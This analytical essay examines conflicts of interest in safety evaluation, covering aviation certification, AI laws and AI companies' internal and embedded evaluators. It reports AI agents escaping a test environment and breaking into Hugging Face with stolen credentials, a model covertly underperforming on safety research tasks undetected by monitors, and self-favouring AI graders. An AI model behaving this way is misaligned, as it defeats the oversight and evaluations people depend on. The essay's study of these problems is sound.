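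In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. An FAA audit then examined 89 aspects of Boeing's 737 production, and Boeing failed 33, The New York Times reported. The FAA itself had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate since 2019, including the Alaska aircraft's, but an outside inspector at the end of the production line could not see the missing bolts behind a finished wall. In October 2024 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was also ineffective.

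Boeing has since regained the power to issue these certificates. The FAA (2025) allowed it to issue them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) extended this to all aircraft of both models. It reported that findings about production quality over eight months had been "comparable" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

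Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a clever way to compare an insider with an outsider, since the factory, the aircraft and the rules stayed the same. But the FAA published no figures, so the public cannot judge how large a difference the trial could have detected. Boeing also knew that the FAA was watching and that good results would restore its powers. The trial covered the last step of production, while the MAX's fatal fault was in the design, so the trial provides little evidence about whether Boeing's employees should judge new software.

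### The case for delegation

The FAA's defenders point out that flying became extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification. After a crash in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another that killed more than one person. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the certification system was effective and did not recommend abandoning delegation. Other countries' regulators have similar programmes, according to *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, a reference article that cites an international review of the MAX.

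In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all certification work itself. JDA Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???* estimates that an individual designee could do in weeks what might take the agency months. The FAA's 2025 rules shift more delegation from individual designees to organisations such as Boeing's unit because managing organisations is "more efficient", according to a passage quoted in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

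This is a good case for keeping some delegation, but weaker evidence that the manufacturer's stake does no harm, because engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades and no comparable country certified airliners without delegating. There are also usually options between full delegation and none. For example, the FAA could leave the routine work with Boeing but pay the authorised employees itself from a levy.

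Aviation also has a safeguard that AI mostly lacks. Airliner crashes are public, and investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find, so a manufacturer that certifies a bad design can expect the fault to become public eventually. A hiring tool can wrongly reject good applicants for years without anyone noticing.

### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including hiring, education, access to essential services and migration. For most of these, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) follows a route called internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would do the following:

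1. It decides whether its system counts as high-risk. The Act lets it conclude that a listed system is not, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, although a system that profiles people always counts.
2. It builds the system to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.
3. It checks its own quality management, technical documents, development process and plans for monitoring.
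4. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.
5. It monitors the system in use, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

No outside body has to examine the ranking software before employers use it. National authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. An employee who assesses software under internal control works only for the provider, whereas Boeing's employees had a duty to the regulator while they assessed the company's aircraft.

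Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must have them checked by a licensed outside assessor, called a notified body, if they have not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for the product, which often require a notified body too. But providers usually choose and pay their notified body, so they still have a customer's influence over the assessment.

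The EU's legislators defended internal control as a starting point because they thought professional certifiers did not yet have enough experience with AI. That worry is reasonable, since a compulsory check by people who do not know how to test the system would add cost and give false assurance. The legislators also gave the European Commission the power to require outside assessment for more uses later.

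Nobody has yet seen how well the route works, because its obligations are not in force. The EU postponed them in 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out:

| Systems | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education (previously 2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

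Except for those meant for public authorities, listed systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their providers substantially modify them afterwards. This gives providers some reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

Delays in writing technical standards contributed to the postponement. The standards matter under internal control because they are the only part of the assessment that the provider does not run. A vague standard would let the provider choose the metric and the pass mark as well. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office inspection powers and sole supervision over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This should help with enforcement after launch, but the provider's own assessment may still be the only one before launch.

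### New York City's independent audits

New York City tried a stricter rule for hiring tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the city's Local Law 144 one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has needed an audit no more than a year old. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a direct financial interest in either.

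The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks other laws against discrimination. The audit also does not have to examine whether the tool picks good employees.

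For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, under 5%, and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because some used no such tool and others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs.

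Enforcement did little to resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies under the same law and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Different cases therefore cannot explain the gap, though some of the potential violations might not be confirmed on closer review.

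The department also relied heavily on complaints, but received two about hiring tools in two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, let alone that the employer should have published an audit. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

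New York's law requires the auditor to be independent of the tool but leaves the employer to decide whether to have an audit, whom to hire and, in practice, whether to publish. The low number of audits suggests that a requirement for outside evaluation does little if the owner can decide, unchecked, that it does not apply. The low number is poor evidence against independent auditing, which the law hardly tested.

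### State laws on outside audits

Several American states are now passing laws that require outside checks on AI companies. Illinois is the first to require annual audits of the largest developers. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the audit requirement will apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

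Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, then hire an auditor to check whether it complies with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditor must report material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Auditors need relevant expertise and must avoid specified conflicts of interest (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

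The auditor's access improves on voluntary agreements, which a company can narrow or end. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer still writes most of the standard, including how much risk is too much. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The records office would be in a similar position if it hired an outsider to check that it had followed a testing policy written by its own head.

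The developer also makes the redactions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and generally has to explain why. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for years, so a court might obtain it after an accident, but a regulator may not learn of a problem in time to prevent the accident.

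Under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, companies can choose whether to use an independent verification organisation, an outside body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. A state agency has until January 2028 to set rules for designating these organisations. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone later sues the company, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

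Banning payment by result removes only the crudest incentive. A verifier still depends on repeat business, as New York's car-testing garages did.

Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 until March 2031 with up to five verifiers. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each organisation applying to be a verifier proposes the harms it will cover, its definition of acceptable risk, its metrics and its targets, and the state consumer protection department decides whether to approve the application. An AI company could therefore choose among up to five standards as well as up to five verifiers. Fathom, a non-profit group that campaigns for such organisations, describes a more limited role for verifiers, in which the state sets the safety goals and they develop the technical criteria.

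A verified company can use the verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model, but not against the state's own enforcement. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Companies have some reason to prefer a respected verifier, since evidence from a lenient one might not impress a jury. The state can also drop a verifier if a model it approved causes the harm the verifier was checking for and the verifier's methods were at fault.

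The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. Serious injuries or lawsuits may take longer to appear, so the first evaluation will probably provide more evidence about how many companies took part than about whether verified models are safer.

The table compares who controls the check under each law:

| Law | Must a company have the check? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who sets the standard? | What the public sees |
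|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | Yes, if high-risk | The provider assesses itself | The Act and technical standards | A declaration and a database entry |
| New York City | Yes, if the tool is covered | The employer | The city sets the metric, with no pass mark | A summary |
| Illinois | Yes, for large developers | The developer | Mostly the developer, on subjects set by law | A summary and a redacted report |
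| California | No | The company | The verifier proposes methods and the state sets criteria | No duty to publish the audit |
| Connecticut | No | The company, from up to five | The verifier proposes and the state approves | Public transparency, in a form the law leaves open |

In every row, the company with a stake in the result either does the assessment or chooses who does. Two federal proposals would require frontier developers to use licensed verifiers every six months, but Congress had passed neither by October 2026.

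### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose to take this choice away, citing the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, which would hire the evaluators:

1. Companies pay a compulsory fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems will need.
2. A fund administrator, which neither the companies nor the evaluators help to govern, invites qualified evaluators to bid for each job with a plan of what they will test and how.
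3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects inadequate plans and then compares the costs of the rest. A company can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of skill, but cannot pick one.
4. The fund pays the evaluator for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults.
5. A reserve pays for retests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block them.

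An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding data. At the records office, the fund would choose the testers, and they could refuse to clear the tool if the office withheld the faxes.

The best evidence for this plan is the Gujarat pollution experiment, which combined a central fund with random assignment and unannounced repeat measurements. Kalkar and colleagues propose versions of all three, but their reserve would pay for repeat tests only when particular risks or evidence justified them. A separate body would review the quality of randomly selected evaluations. If that review mainly examines records, it may miss an evaluator who kept good paperwork but reported false results, so repeating a random share of the tests would be safer.

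The precedents cited from other industries are only partly comparable. American listed companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees help pay for the US drug regulator's review of clinical trials, but the companies design and run the trials. Meta's Oversight Board has an independent trust, but depends on Meta to refill it. These examples show that a government can collect money from an industry at arm's length, but not that a central body can match evaluators to hundreds of different AI tools.

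The supply of evaluators is a harder problem. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is small, overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and may share their views about which risks matter. A fund can stop a company from choosing a sympathetic evaluator, but it helps little if most qualified evaluators are sympathetic or hope to work for the company. The proposal bars evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, but it does not settle how to handle political or ideological bias, which is harder to declare than a shareholding.

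Bidding also takes time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of only about two months between model releases at leading companies. The fund could sign contracts with several evaluators in advance and assign them at short notice. But the evaluators would then have less chance to tailor their plans to a hospital or a school, which is the kind of testing Kalkar and colleagues most want.

The administrator would control the work and income of every evaluator, so an evaluator might avoid findings that annoyed the administrator, as it once avoided findings that annoyed a client. The proposal tries to limit this with published rules, conflict-of-interest declarations and annual public audits of the fund. Its authors also have a stake, since they work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from compulsory fees. Most of the institutions in the plan, including the fund administrator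 and the bodies that would certify evaluators, do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

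## Internal evaluation teams at AI companies

Much of the testing of a new AI model takes place inside the company that built it. The leading developers have written frameworks for this testing that set capability thresholds, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Staff test for these dangerous capabilities and also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

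A company that tests carelessly for dangerous capabilities will probably find fewer of them, which is convenient for the company. In more usual tests, carelessness can hurt the evaluators instead, as it would if the analysts at the records office tested their tool carelessly and it scored badly.

### Who tests and who decides

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), colleagues criticise the draft. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development and release. The board of directors normally sees the report after they have approved it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake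 in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. That is a lot of power for one employee, but there are some checks. The board must approve any change to the policy, at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether the decisions were right.

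The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. Requiring their approval here is sensible because a company with competitors can nearly always make that argument. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar", and Anthropic judges whether a model has reached it. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

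The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the company's leadership. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The board can reverse leadership's decision. When OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

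In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers. WIRED reported that after Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, his interim successor, Saachi Jain, began reporting to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Safety staff may well hear about problems sooner this way, but Jain's boss also runs research that a bad test result could delay.

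That August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The dispute seems to be mostly about whether specialists spread across several groups still count as a team. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February, after 16 months.

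Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review a model that comes close to a threshold. According to the company's documentation for the Gemini 2.5 models, staff from outside the development team also run "assurance" tests. They give the developers only the general findings and keep the test prompts secret, so the developers can't tune the model to those prompts.

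The table applies the eight separations to the staff who do the testing, as far as the published documents describe them:

| Separation | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different staff | Not specified | Partly, through the advisory group | Yes, for assurance tests |
| Separate reporting line | Partly, since the board and trust receive the reports | Partly, through the board's committee | Internal bodies only |
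| Separate budget | No | No | No |
| Outside choice of evaluator | Only for outside reviewers, whom the trust approves | No | No |
| Outside standard-setting | No | No | No |
| Guaranteed access to evidence | In practice, as employees | In practice, as employees | In practice, as employees |
| Right to publish | No, although outside reviewers have it | No | No |
| Power to stop deployment | No, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer objects | No, but the board can | No, but internal bodies review |

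The main advantage of internal teams is their access. But all three companies write their own thresholds, and in theory, having outsiders set the standards should reduce bias more than any other separation of roles.

### Findings that changed a release

Internal tests have sometimes led to costly precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include software that blocks dangerous requests and extra security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

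In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The largest delay so far is harder to credit to an evaluation team. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends largely on its developers' choices and on how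 societies govern it. A pause costs the company sales, so this is decent evidence that its leaders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but not that they would do so because an internal tester told them to.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because companies have good reason to publicise delays that make them look careful, while warnings that managers ignored usually stay private.

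In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings.

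According to the same letter, OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also built new monitors. When it replayed the Hugging Face breach, the monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a new attack because the developers already know what the monitors need to catch.

### Thresholds that move as models approach

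A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. Anthropic publishes a history of its changes, which makes it unusually easy to check:

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between evaluations rose from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late |
| 14 May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 eight days later |
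| 24 February 2026 | A complete rewrite of the policy | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the AI research threshold hard to rule out |
| 2 April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Readers had found the old wording ambiguous |
| 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic wanted to "better track the threat model of concern" |

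The February rewrite was the most important. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

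The argument about competitors is serious, and I would not expect a threshold written in 2023 to suit the models of 2026. But a company would also want to believe that argument as its models got closer to the threshold. The timing is a reason to examine the changes closely, although some of the amendments added oversight, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the trust its powers over outside review.

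The wording of a threshold can affect how hard it is to reach. The old text of Anthropic's AI research threshold could have meant that AI doubled either researchers' productivity or the speed of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

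Anthropic nevertheless declared in November 2026, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

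The declaration was inconvenient for Anthropic, which counts in its favour. Investors can also sue a company that leaves a major risk out of such a filing, so the law may have encouraged it to be candid. The practical effect is less clear, because the policy requires outside review of reports on a *model* that crosses the threshold and does not specify whether a company-wide declaration would count.

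Anthropic has also admitted breaking its own rules. In its 2024 review, it reported that, besides the late evaluations, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. Such omissions make a model look safer than it is. Few outsiders would have learned of these lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them. However, Anthropic itself judged that they posed minimal risk, and one of its remedies was to give itself more time.

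### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess a new model, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Chen confirmed in a 2026 memo that release cycles had since "come down greatly", but didn't say how much testing time the company had cut.

Automation can make up for some lost time. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and marked the goal as complete in October.

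If an automated system can match hundreds of motivated outsiders, a short test is not necessarily weak. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result. The comparison also covered only one type of safeguard, where it is fairly clear what counts as a successful attack. Testers looking for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour may need time to notice that something is odd, and running more automated attacks is a poor substitute for that time.

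### Evaluators who own shares

Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an internal evaluator may lose money when a release is delayed. Anthropic's policy bars an outside reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation are also barred from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The policy has no such rule for the in-house experts who write the Risk Report.

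Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of her company's shares and finds a problem that delays a model. If the delay lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $50,000. Her shares also give her a reason to be careful, since they could lose far more value after a disaster. But the share price reflects only the company's losses, and a catastrophe could harm millions of people with no connection to the company.

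I know of no study that compares AI evaluators who own shares with those who don't. Banning share ownership might help less than hoped, because the forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them had no financial stake in their scores. An evaluator without shares may still favour a model that colleagues have spent months building.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Internal evaluators can only change a decision if they feel free to report bad news. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

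OpenAI said an investigation had found that the fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no public details.

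The researchers gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in online posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang said OpenAI blamed her for having access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

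According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make it hard for either side to prove what the chats contained.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect some of its information even from well-meaning outsiders, and Bloomberg reported that the case partly concerned the design of its infrastructure, which would be valuable to a thief. But the researchers have given specific explanations, and OpenAI has not answered them in detail. The letter also raises a problem that exists whoever is right. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will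 talk less to outside evaluators, who depend on them to find out where to look.

Californian law protects whistleblowers who report a problem internally or go to the government or law enforcement, but not those who go to private groups or the press, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI (in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and withheld judgement on the firings.

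OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024. He said the company told him that a major reason was a memo about security he had sent to the board. The immediate trigger was a document he had shared with outside researchers, believing he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027–2028, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

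Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, wrote that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central, which cited an article in WIRED. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism.

Anthropic's policy has more explicit protections for staff. They can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the options must include a board member. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. However, the reporting system is for breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who thinks a threshold is too lenient, which may be the more important disagreement.

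### Models that assess models

AI models now do part of the evaluators' work, including marking answers, searching logs for misbehaviour and attacking other models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude models. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used inside a company could manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

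A simpler worry is that an AI grader might favour its own answers. This is hard to test because a good model's answers will often be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers could be checked. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But models also favoured their own answers when these were wrong, and in those cases the stronger models were more biased. Letting the grader reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

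For tasks without a single correct answer, researchers can compare a model's scores with human ratings. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality of the answers explained, and also favoured other models from the same company. A company that uses its previous model to grade a new one may therefore get an inflated score without anybody intending it. Both models in the study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

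In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Its responses did not disclose the worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

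The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. If a company asked such a model to build a safety test, it might unknowingly get a weak one, which would make the next model look safer than it was.

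None of this is a conflict of interest in the human sense, because Astra has no shares or career, and nobody has shown that it gains anything when a test goes badly. Giving it a different manager or a separate budget would therefore not help. Adding more copies of the model may not help much either, because they are likely to share the same bias, whereas human evaluators would disagree with each other. A company could instead use graders from several developers, have people re-mark a sample of the answers, and present the same task under two descriptions, as OpenAI did.

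The human conflict of interest returns when someone chooses which AI model will grade the tests. Some AI judges are far more lenient than others, so a team that wants its model released can pick a lenient one. Google DeepMind hides the test prompts from developers, but that would not prevent this. The company would also have to commit to a grader before anyone saw the scores.

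## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Employees who test their own company's models can see almost everything, but the company controls their pay and careers. Outside testers are more independent, though they have less access. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but a team that tests a model for a few weeks learns little about how the company trained or monitors it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders the same access as employees.

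### Promises and contracts

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), asks every leading AI company to take in a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, followed on 12 September, pledging to do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

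Anthropic's first agreement, on 18 September, was with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

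METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI, followed on 15 October. Six of its employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this test poorly, since Anthropic pays it and Accenture's programmers use Anthropic's software.

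OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models; and the research lab Transluce. The evaluators can see saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers, but only as far as each assessment requires. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Under them, evaluators may have to negotiate before following a surprising lead into another part of the company, whereas evaluators with an employee's access would not.

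METR's main job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR decides what to look for, but only within that run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that its client might buy has a reason to please the client, but refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent.

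The table compares three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free use of its models | Anthropic | Apollo normally charges a market rate |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Models, alignment and safeguards | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI |
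| Access | Much like an employee's | Meant to be like an employee's | What the assessment needs |
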